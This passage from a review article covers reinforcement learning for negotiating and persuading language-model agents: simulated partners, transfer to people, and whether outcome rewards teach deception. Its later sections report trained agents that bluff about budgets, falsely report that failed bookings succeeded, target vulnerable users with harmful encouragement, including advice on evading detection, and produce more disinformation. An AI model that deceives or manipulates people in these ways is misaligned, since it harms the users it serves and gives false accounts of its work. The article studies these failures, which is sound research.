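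A seller could get much the same result by holding out for a high price, without working out which buyer has the largest budget. In this market, only one buyer can afford to pay more than 80 per cent of the list price. In one conversation about a stroller accessory listed at 34.99 dollars, the seller told one buyer after another that it would not go below the list price. The buyer with the largest budget raised its bid from 10.45 to 18 and then to 32.50 dollars, which the seller accepted. The other two buyers had budgets of 17.64 and 25.83 dollars, so neither could have paid that much.

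The second test supports this explanation. Once the budgets could overlap, the trained seller's share of deals with the richest buyer fell to 70.7 per cent. GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69.1 per cent, although it contacted only about one of the five buyers on average. The trained seller kept its advantage on price.

This test also shows less about new partners than about new market conditions. Liu and colleagues varied the buyers by using versions saved at updates 50, 60 and 70 of the same training run, so they had all learned to bargain in the same way.

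### Training both sides without a shared reward

Even a tough fixed partner cannot adjust when the agent finds a weakness. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained the agent and its partner together in *IB-RL* (Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning). The tasks were dividing items and making telephone sales calls in which the agent tries to get a customer's permission to contact them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app.

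The two sides are separate networks trained on the same conversations. Each has its own reward, which GRPO compares only with the same side's rewards in other conversations, and each network is updated only on the words it wrote. In telephone sales, the customer is rewarded for behaving realistically, so it has no incentive to give in or to refuse everything.

Removing this isolation reduced the share of test customers the sales agent persuaded in at least one of three calls from 89.6 to 38.0 per cent. When both sides received the same reward, they developed habits that raised it without making the agent better at selling to other customers.

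Keeping separate rewards but pooling them for the comparison also lowered the figure, to 78.8 per cent. If sales rewards average 0.3 and customer rewards average 0.8, the pooled average is 0.55. A sales conversation that scores 0.4 is good for sales but below the pooled average, so the update discourages what worked.

Training both sides at once is also unstable, for the reasons that led earlier researchers to freeze the partner. Wang and colleagues therefore updated the customer half as often as the sales agent, with a learning rate a tenth as large. In 30 per cent of updates, one side also faced an older version of the other. Without these two measures, the sales agent's reward collapsed after about 25 updates and its messages became repetitive.

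For the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, and each agent called every customer three times. The last column below gives the average success rate per call, which can be calculated from the other three columns. All the trained agents are versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

| Sales agent | Success in at least one call | At least two | All three | Average per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 62.8% | 22.2% | 4.8% | 29.9% |
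| Fixed customer (Qwen) | 78.8% | 39.6% | 10.4% | 42.9% |
| Fixed customer (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 84.6% | 54.4% | 19.6% | 52.9% |
| Three fixed customer models | 64.2% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| IB-RL | 89.6% | 63.2% | 23.8% | 58.9% |
| GLM-5.2, prompted | 85.4% | 56.4% | 20.2% | 54.0% |

Reward training against DeepSeek V4 Pro produced most of the improvement, raising the success rate per call from 29.9 to 52.9 per cent. Training the customer too added another 6 points. Practising against three different fixed models barely helped, which resembles the instability Chawla and colleagues found when they varied the partner.

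However, these agents learned from more than the final outcome. The outcome made up 80 per cent of the sales reward, and scores for individual turns made up the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged both.

The item-division agents learned only from their own points and a penalty for invalid moves. The two trained with IB-RL reached a deal in 94.8 and 92.9 per cent of conversations with GLM-5.2, a model neither had encountered in training. The best agent trained against a fixed partner reached one in 88.4 per cent. Counting conversations without a deal as 0, the IB-RL agents averaged about 5.6 and 6.3 points out of 10, compared with 5.2 for the other agent.

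Wang and colleagues argue that agents trained against a fixed partner learn to exploit its particular habits. Their results support this for one training partner but not for another. An agent trained against a Qwen model reached a deal with that model 89.7 per cent of the time, but only 59.6 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, than with DeepSeek.

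The DeepSeek-trained agent's agreement rate fell from 86.4 to 46.2 per cent when it negotiated with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of overfitting, but two stubborn agents can deadlock simply because neither concedes, as copies of Chawla and colleagues' agent did in 2023.

### Changing a model's opinion

An agent arguing about an opinion has no price to anchor, so any improvement has to come from what it writes. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained the small Llama-3.2-3B to argue for controversial claims. Its partner, a fixed Llama-3.1-8B, gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The reward was based on how far the partner moved towards the claim.

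Cheng and You borrowed this set-up from Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which one side decides what information to reveal and the other updates its beliefs rationally. They trained on about 2,700 examples from collections of debates and arguments and tested on 475. The table shows the average change in position after one message and after three rounds of conversation. The figures for trained models are from PPO, a reinforcement learning method that usually relies on a second network to predict the reward. GRPO gave similar results.

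| Partner | Untrained 3B | Trained 3B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training), one message | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three rounds | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B, one message | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B, three rounds | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three rounds | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

The persuader also improved with both partners it had not trained against, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. With a single message, it came close to DeepSeek-R1 on these two partners. In longer conversations it had less effect than DeepSeek-R1, and less than a third as much with the Llama partner.

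The choice of partner mattered more than the training. Over three rounds, the untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.34 positions, while the trained one moved Llama by 0.38. A large effect in a study like this may therefore come mainly from a partner that is easy to persuade.

Cheng and You report that the trained persuader gave more information and made better-calibrated claims. They did not test which of these changes influenced the partner. Their result is still better evidence of learned persuasion than a lower negotiated price, because the persuader could not succeed just by naming a different number and waiting.

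### What the successes have in common

In nearly all these studies, a program can determine the result from a formal move, such as an accepted price or a chosen position, without judging the conversation. Telephone sales is a partial exception, but the customer still records its decision as a formal move. Two people who read 200 of those conversations each agreed with the recorded outcome 92 per cent of the time.

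The rewards are also mostly graded. If four buyers pay 30, 35, 40 and 56 dollars for the cologne, their rewards are 0.79, 0.64, 0.49 and 0, so the agent can learn from each conversation. A reward that depends only on acceptance or refusal provides much less information, so Liu, Shen and colleagues added belief rewards.

Hua and colleagues shaped their rewards further in the three tasks with several items or terms. They first calculated a score $m$ that the agent could expect from a fair and efficient deal. If the agent's actual score is $z$, its reward is

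$$r = \frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The reward still runs from 0 to 1, but it rises fastest around $m$. If $m$ is 0.6, improving the score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.15 to the reward, while improving it from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.08. The agent therefore gains most from turning a weak deal into a reasonable one.

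In both price studies by Liu and colleagues, programs also constrained the partner by blocking sales below cost and bids above budget, which removed some easy ways to exploit a confused model. But the partner had no other customers, no memory and no reason to resent an insulting offer, so opening with a very low one carried little risk.

The starting model also matters, because reward training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already tries occasionally. For this reason, Hua and colleagues used imitation to introduce bargaining behaviour in the price tasks. Tabacof and Joglekar tested the effect of model size more directly. They trained four versions of Gemma 4 and tested each in 1,152 negotiations against two buyers not used in training. Their score is the seller's normalized result, or −0.3 if there is no deal.

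| Seller | Score before training | Gain at the lower learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.42 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.43 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.53 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.54 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

Larger models gained more at the lower rate, but the 4.5B model gained most at the higher rate, so size only partly explains why the small models had learned so little. The two smaller models also have a different architecture from the larger ones, and each version had only one training run.

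These results also suggest caution about comparisons with frontier models. Before any reward training, the 12B seller scored 0.525, already above Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.515 and GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.504, so beating these two models was not difficult. Reward training raised its score to 0.601.

Training at a higher rate can also make an agent dependent on one kind of partner. At ten times the lower rate, the 2.3B seller gained 0.050 overall, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. Both buyers it had trained against were GPT models. It had also begun to include fragments of its coded offers in its messages, 91.6 per cent of which contained them.

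None of these studies varied the reward, the partner and the starting model one at a time, so it is uncertain which matters most. Bergemann and colleagues also used formal offers, a fixed partner and a graded surplus reward, but their reward training undid most of the gains from imitation, so these features together are not sufficient. The reward formula probably contributed, but a single failed run can also result from poor settings. For example, Tabacof and Joglekar's 2.3B seller would have seemed unable to learn to negotiate if they had tried only the lower rate.

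## Do gains against simulated partners carry over to people?

Gains against simulated partners carry over to people only in part, and sometimes not at all. The buyer agent trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues got low prices from language models, but a person might have walked away from its opening offers. The best-controlled evidence comes from studies of writing assistants, where researchers changed only the simulated partner.

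### One assistant, four simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against four simulated users, all built from the same 14B model. The simplest was prompted to play a person with a goal, such as shortening a text. The second started with a real person's opening message and role-played the rest. The third had a randomly chosen personality, such as impatient. They fine-tuned the fourth on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and OpenAI's models.

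Each practice conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two language models then scored it from 0 to 10, and the average was the assistant's only reward. The judges were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer from the conversation.

In the test with people, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained against the simplest role-player won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent against the untrained assistant, with a margin of error of about four points. It also won 57.3 per cent of comparisons with the assistant trained against the role-player.

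Participants did not try the assistants trained against the two better role-players. On WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real requests, those assistants beat the untrained one 59.9 and 61.3 per cent of the time. The assistant trained against the simplest role-player did so 55.4 per cent of the time, and the one trained against the fine-tuned user 68.4 per cent. Real opening messages and varied personalities therefore closed almost half of the gap between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned user. WildBench's requests also come from WildChat, which may favour the fine-tuned user, but the writing study does not have this problem.

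Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100. The second fine-tuned user learned from later conversations with other assistants, and no assistant trained with it.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with personalities | Trained with fine-tuned user |
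|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player gained 20 points with that partner but only 12 with the fine-tuned users. The one trained with the fine-tuned user scored highest with every partner, even role-players it had not trained with. Its lead over an assistant trained with a role-player grew as conversations with the fine-tuned user got longer, because the user's later messages were harder to handle.

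This test is an easy way to check whether an agent has adapted too closely to one partner, but it is less useful for predicting how much people will benefit. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player still gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulated users, yet people did not prefer it to the untrained one. The same two judges supplied the training rewards and these scores, so part of the gain may be specific to those judges.

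Using a larger model to role-play users did not significantly improve results. The assistant trained with Qwen3-32B playing users with personalities beat the untrained one 63.3 per cent of the time on WildBench, compared with 61.3 per cent when the original 14B model played the users. Enlarging the fine-tuned user model from 14B to 32B raised the win rate from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent.

Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Real users leave out details, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Fine-tuning teaches a model to predict messages like these, and the larger fine-tuned models predicted them more accurately.

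### Customers who are too cooperative

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, directly compared simulated customers with people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders under a company's rules, and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

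They combined the results into a realism index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores compare the customers' behaviour: their style, how they give information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterwards. For a behaviour that occurs at rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the score is

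$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

For example, people were polite in 15.3 per cent of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0 per cent, which gives a score of about 48. Short messages made up 29.0 per cent of people's turns and 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7, so the simulator differed from people much more than the groups differed from one another.

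The simulators tended to be too cooperative. A simulated customer might give a name, an email address and an order number in its first message, whereas a person would just ask for help with a return. Simulators also complained less when the agent made things difficult. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks.

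Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a description of the differences to a simulator's prompt. In a trial on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more realistic, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulators fine-tuned to behave like people did not close the gap either. UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on WildChat like the simulated user of Suh and colleagues, scored only 62.0 on the index. It sometimes slipped out of its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

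The difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the writing study. WildChat contains people's requests for help from a chatbot, and Suh and colleagues trained and tested their assistants on such requests. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about a particular order or flight, and WildChat gives a model little practice at that. Fine-tuning on human messages therefore probably works best when the messages come from the task the agent will do. Zhou and colleagues also did not train agents against these simulators, so a simulator with a low index might still be a useful training partner.

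Even a simulator whose messages look human may produce too narrow a range of behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examines this range for 24 simulators in coding and writing conversations. For each task, a language model described the user's behaviour in 5,000 real conversations and 5,000 simulated ones. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. The resulting measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

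Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users in coding, differing from them by 0.246, but it differed by 0.466 in writing. It seldom produced the short, commanding messages that people send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that people usually leave out. UserLM-8B came closest in writing, at 0.411, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

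Randomly choosing between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the difference in coding to 0.226. Mixing two similar simulators did not help. Varied partners are therefore useful only if they make different mistakes. This may partly explain why Wang, Cai and colleagues' sales agent gained so little from practising with three customer models.

### What changes when the partner can lose

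These three studies cover writing, coding and customer service, where the user and the agent mostly want the same result, so we can't predict from their percentages how well a negotiating agent will do with people.

The reason for the failures should still apply. An agent can learn to deal only with behaviour its partner shows, and prompted models are polite and cooperative in many roles. This matters more in bargaining than in customer service, where an agent still learns to solve the customer's problem even if the simulated customer is easy. A buyer that practises with an easy seller learns to make demands that people may refuse, as they did in the tests of 2017 and 2023.

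Simulated partners are easier to make realistic for price haggling than for persuasion. A program can stop a simulated seller from accepting less than its cost, so at least this part of its behaviour is realistic whatever it writes, although people also refuse prices they could afford. Persuasion has no such limit to enforce, so realism depends entirely on how the simulated persuadee responds to words.

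It is less clear that fine-tuning the partner on human messages would help a negotiator. Lewis and colleagues' frozen imitation model was already trained on human messages, and it agreed too readily, perhaps partly because few people in its data had faced an opponent as stubborn as a reward-trained agent.

To solve this problem, a developer would need recordings of people under pressure from hard bargainers, including conversations that those people left. Even a million ordinary chats would not be enough, because they contain few examples of people refusing a bad offer. The developer would also need to update the recordings as the agent finds new tactics. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes during training.

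Researchers have also begun to use human data to build simulated partners for persuasion. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users on human conversations and lets agents practise with them, including on persuasion tasks. However, it evaluates the agents with nine language-model simulators, and transfer to people "remains untested". Agreement among the nine is limited evidence of transfer, since models from different companies can share habits.

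### Persuadees who believe what they hear repeated

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) exposed a further weakness in prompted persuadees by comparing a deliberately bad persuader with five strong language models. All of them tried to change the opinions of simulated persuadees, but the bad persuader only stated in every message that the claim was true, or that it was false, depending on its side.

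The bad persuader ranked second of six with an ordinary prompted persuadee, and first when the persuadee's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. It ranked last with a third persuadee, whose beliefs were updated by a program using explicit rules of probability and the strength of each argument.

An agent rewarded for swaying either of the first two persuadees could therefore get a high reward by repeating itself. Han and colleagues trained their persuaders on opinions reported by prompted models, as did Cheng and You, so the same weakness could have inflated both sets of results.

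Moore and colleagues did not test the repeated sentence on people, who might also be somewhat swayed by it. They did record how people's opinions changed in four-message conversations with GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their opinions. The other 40 shifted by about 44 points out of 100 on average, mostly early on, and then partly shifted back.

A language-model judge also rated the persuadee with explicit rules as more human than the ordinary prompted persuadee, with scores of 81.3 and 64.7 out of 100. Real people scored 80.0. But when the researchers compared the two simulators with individual people's changes of belief on one topic, the average errors were almost the same, 0.143 and 0.145. The rules clearly made the persuadee harder to fool, but there is only weak evidence that they made it more like a particular person.

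### A persuader that did worse in simulation

A realistic persuader can also look worse than it is. In *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), an agent phones residents and tries to persuade them to evacuate before a wildfire arrives. At each turn, a selector chooses one of several strategies, such as being more directive or more empathetic. The selector learned from past evacuation dialogues, with a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared the agent with a plain prompted model and with one that could look up examples from the same dialogues.

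The selector succeeded in 17 of 27 conversations with simulated residents, compared with 22 for the plain model and 21 for the model with examples. When people played the residents, it succeeded in 44 of 54, compared with 42 for the plain model and 35 for the model with examples. The selector did worst in simulation and best with people, but it led the plain model by only two conversations with people, and the change in order may be due to chance.

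People also made demands that the simulation had missed. For example, those playing Ross, a resident who is a driver stranded with elderly passengers, wanted a definite plan for transport, but the agents often gave only vague assurances.

Zhang, Das and colleagues then wrote requirements like this into the simulated residents' instructions. In a new simulation, an improved selector succeeded 92 per cent of the time, the plain model 88 per cent and the model with examples 78 per cent. The ranking is the same as with people, but it is not independent confirmation, because the researchers had used the human results to change the simulated residents.

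### Rewriting the weak turns

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, tried to keep closer to human behaviour by starting from recorded conversations. They used the donation dialogues of Wang, Shi and colleagues. Few of the persuaders in them were experts, so the data contain many missed chances. The method, called hindsight regeneration, creates better examples in three steps:

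1. A language model reads a whole dialogue, including how it ended, and suggests better replies for the persuader's weak turns.
2. A second model, fine-tuned on the human dialogues, continues the conversation from each new reply to the end.
3. A third model estimates how much the persuadee would have donated, using real dialogues and donations as examples.

Revising a reply after seeing the partner's response is easier than finding the right reply during the conversation. Suppose a persuader tells a sad story and the partner answers that charities waste money. A model given this answer can go back and replace the story with facts about how the charity spends donations.

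An unrealistic partner could cause trouble in the second step. Hong and colleagues found that language models without fine-tuning wrote "overly agreeable" replies for the persuadee, which made the new conversations go too well. They therefore fine-tuned the model. For some conversations, they used a version trained only on the least successful quarter of the dialogues, so that the persuadee would be hard to convince.

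These steps produced five times as much data as the original collection. The agent, a 7B LLaMA model, then trained offline, meaning that it learned from this fixed collection without holding new conversations. Networks estimated the expected donation after each possible next word, and the agent chose words according to

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is a possible next word, and $\pi_\beta$ is the imitation model's probability. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected donation if the agent writes that word, and $V(s)$ is the value of the conversation before the agent writes it. Suppose the imitation model assigns two words equal probability, but one leads to an expected donation of 0.80 dollars and the other to 0.40. With $\alpha = 5$, the agent is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely to choose the first word as the second.

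Training on estimated values can also combine good parts of different dialogues. In one dialogue, a persuader might ask a question that reveals the persuadee's worry about waste, but then give up. In another, the persuadee raises the same worry and the persuader answers it well. The agent can learn to ask the question and then give the answer, even if no recorded persuader did both.

Hong and colleagues tested six agents with 15 people, who could donate up to 2 dollars and keep the rest. They also ran 400 conversations per agent with GPT-3.5 as the donor, playing four personalities, half of them unfriendly or sceptical. The table shows the average donation in dollars.

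| Agent | People | Simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to choose a strategy | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to plan ahead | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Imitation of the best human dialogues | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of the best regenerated dialogues | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Offline training on dialogues invented by GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Offline training with hindsight regeneration | 0.57 | 0.85 |

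With simulated donors, the hindsight regeneration agent raised 21 cents more on average than the next best agent, a clear difference over 400 conversations. With people, it raised only 5 cents more, and donations to it had a standard deviation of 75 cents. Even with 45 conversations per agent, three for each person, the 5-cent lead would have a standard error of about 15 cents, so it could easily be due to chance.

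The improvement over imitating the best human dialogues, from $0.31 to $0.57, is more encouraging. But the agent trained on invented dialogues did nearly as well, so most of this improvement may have come from offline reward training rather than from rewriting human conversations.

The order of the other agents also changed. With simulated donors, both imitation agents did better than the prompted GPT-3.5 agents, but with people they did worse. Hong and colleagues say their agent had a larger lead in simulation because there were more sceptical donors there and it was good at answering doubts. That may be right, but a GPT-3.5 donor might also accept an answer that would not persuade a sceptical person.

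### A reward model built from people's answers

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used data from people instead of a simulated persuadee. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their opinions. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect of a conversation is the difference in final opinion between people a model tried to persuade and a control group.

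The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be, based on what had been said so far. They then used it as a reward model. At each turn the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

The score comes from the final outcome, which is a change in a person's opinion. The method is not reinforcement learning, though, because choosing a reply does not change the persuader's network. Dialogue rollouts choose among candidate replies in a similar way, but their predictions come from an imagined partner.

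Choosing replies this way made two open models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, more persuasive by 2.32 percentage points on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Imitating successful conversations also worked poorly in the donation study, perhaps because a successful conversation can contain many messages that did not help.

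The gain was smaller for the commercial models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, with a weighted average of 0.63 points (−0.08 in one experiment and 0.80 in another). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar to one another. If the replies' effects follow a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical reply, so replies that vary half as much give half the gain. Choosing from 20 replies instead of 12 raises the figure only to 1.9.

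These results are stronger evidence of persuasion than a higher score with a simulated persuadee, because the final tests used new people and measured success by their opinions. However, the study measured only what participants said they believed, and did not ask anyone to give money or accept a deal. Participants were also paid, and people who are free to leave may not finish the same conversations. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

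Learning from people also made the open models less accurate. With the reward model, they made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model predicted only changes in opinion, so a false claim that helped the argument could score as well as a true one. The combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 29.7 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average.

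False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive to people. The largest open model made more false claims when told to make up information, but it was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, models that made more claims were generally more persuasive, and the number of false claims made no clear difference after controlling for the total. The inaccuracy may therefore be a side effect of making more claims in each conversation.

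## Does rewarding outcomes teach deception and manipulation?

Rewarding outcomes can teach an agent to deceive, because a lie earns the same reward as an honest argument if both lead to the same result. Researchers have seen this in simulations, where the partner often cannot check what the agent tells it. There is less evidence from people, and it suggests that false claims explain only a small part of trained agents' effectiveness.

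Suppose an honest argument wins a sale 50 per cent of the time and an invented fact wins it 60 per cent. If a sale earns a reward of 1, the invented fact averages 0.6 and the honest argument 0.5, so training makes invented facts more common. Unless the designer adds a penalty, only the partner's scepticism and the starting model's reluctance to lie counteract this.

That reluctance is weak protection. Lewis and colleagues noted in 2017 that their imitation model gave deceptive messages a low probability because the people in its data were mostly honest, but that such messages could still earn a high reward. Newer models sometimes deceive without any such training. *The Point of No Return* (2026) put four reasoning models in situations where deception was useful, such as selling a car or describing outside offers in a negotiation. All four produced examples of deception, although nobody had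 told them to.

People who haggle often understate what they can pay, and many accept this as part of bargaining. A false statement about a product is more serious, because the buyer relies on it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) notes that US consumer law prohibits deceptive sales practices. An agent can also exploit a vulnerable person without saying anything false, for example by encouraging a gambler to keep gambling.

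### Bluffs about priorities and budgets

Lewis and colleagues' agents sometimes showed interest in items that were worthless to them and conceded them later. In one conversation with a person, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. It first asked for the hats and books, leaving the person only the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

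Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive", but the agent that demanded the books may just have been asking for as much as it could get. Worthless items didn't affect its reward, so it had no reason to leave them out of its first demand unless it expected a refusal. It also never claimed to value the books. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this but don't say how many, or whether the imitation model did the same.

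In the cologne negotiation, the buyer trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues offered 30 dollars and falsely told the seller, "I can go no higher." Its budget was 56 dollars, and in its private reasoning for the same message it had noted that even 35 dollars was within budget. The seller believed the claim and accepted. The buyer's reward included no penalty for false statements.

The seller bluffed too. Its cost was $23.24, but it told the buyer it couldn't go below $30. It later concluded in its private reasoning that it could accept $25, then told the buyer it couldn't. The seller was a copy of the buyer's model from before reward training, so the model could already bluff without that training. Training may still have made the buyer bluff more, since before training it had truthfully told the seller that its maximum was $56. But that evidence comes from only two conversations, and Liu, Chen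 and colleagues did not measure how often the buyer lied.

*PieArena* (2026) found that lying was associated with better deals in 3,270 negotiations between language models. A model's share of the deal was about 3.2 percentage points larger for each additional lie per message it told relative to the other side. The difference was usually less than one lie per message, and a typical difference was associated with a share about 1.9 points larger. The lies may not have caused the better deals, but an outcome reward could still reinforce them, because it strengthens whatever an agent did in its more successful conversations.

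### A chatbot that singled out vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when the reward is the user's approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four settings: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant, political questions and advice on risky activities. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and involved no bargaining, but as in persuasion, the reward depended on the partner's reaction.

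Williams and colleagues had a language model play the user and rate each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. They then trained the chatbot, reinforcing the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraging the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

In the booking task, the booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy task, users wanted approval for harmful habits, and the chatbot learned to give it. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised her plan and advised her how to avoid getting caught.

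Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging harmful habits, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy task with only a minority of users giving high ratings for it. The background notes described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

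An example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8. A chatbot that cannot tell the two groups apart gets the highest average rating by giving everyone good advice, unless more than about 55 per cent of its users are vulnerable. A chatbot that can tell them apart gets the highest average rating by encouraging the vulnerable users and giving the others good advice, however few vulnerable users there are.

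The chatbot could identify vulnerable users even when its notes did not say they were gullible. When the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to tell them apart by colour. In another test, the two groups opened their conversations identically, so the chatbot had to work out which was which as it talked. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

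Similarly, training a negotiating agent against mostly sceptical partners may not prevent deception. If the agent can recognize the few trusting partners, it could learn to bluff only with them. Developers might not notice, since the chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

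However, these results all come from simulated users, and parts of the set-up were unrealistic. For example, the booking system failed more often than real ones do, and in the task about risky activities, users who took the risk always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that the results still matter if even a few real users would reward harmful replies.

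### Winning customers, voters and followers

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each message, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred. This training involved no conversation, but like an outcome reward, it depended only on the audience's choice.

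GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages in which it found each problem.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 23.02 | 24.45 |
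| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 7.78 | 6.64 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou tried a second method, which also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. With this method, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts reached 4.79 per cent, nearly three times the original rate.

Some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. The share of Qwen's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, which is about five more pitches in every thousand. Training also didn't help Qwen sell, since its win rate against the untrained model was only 50.08 per cent.

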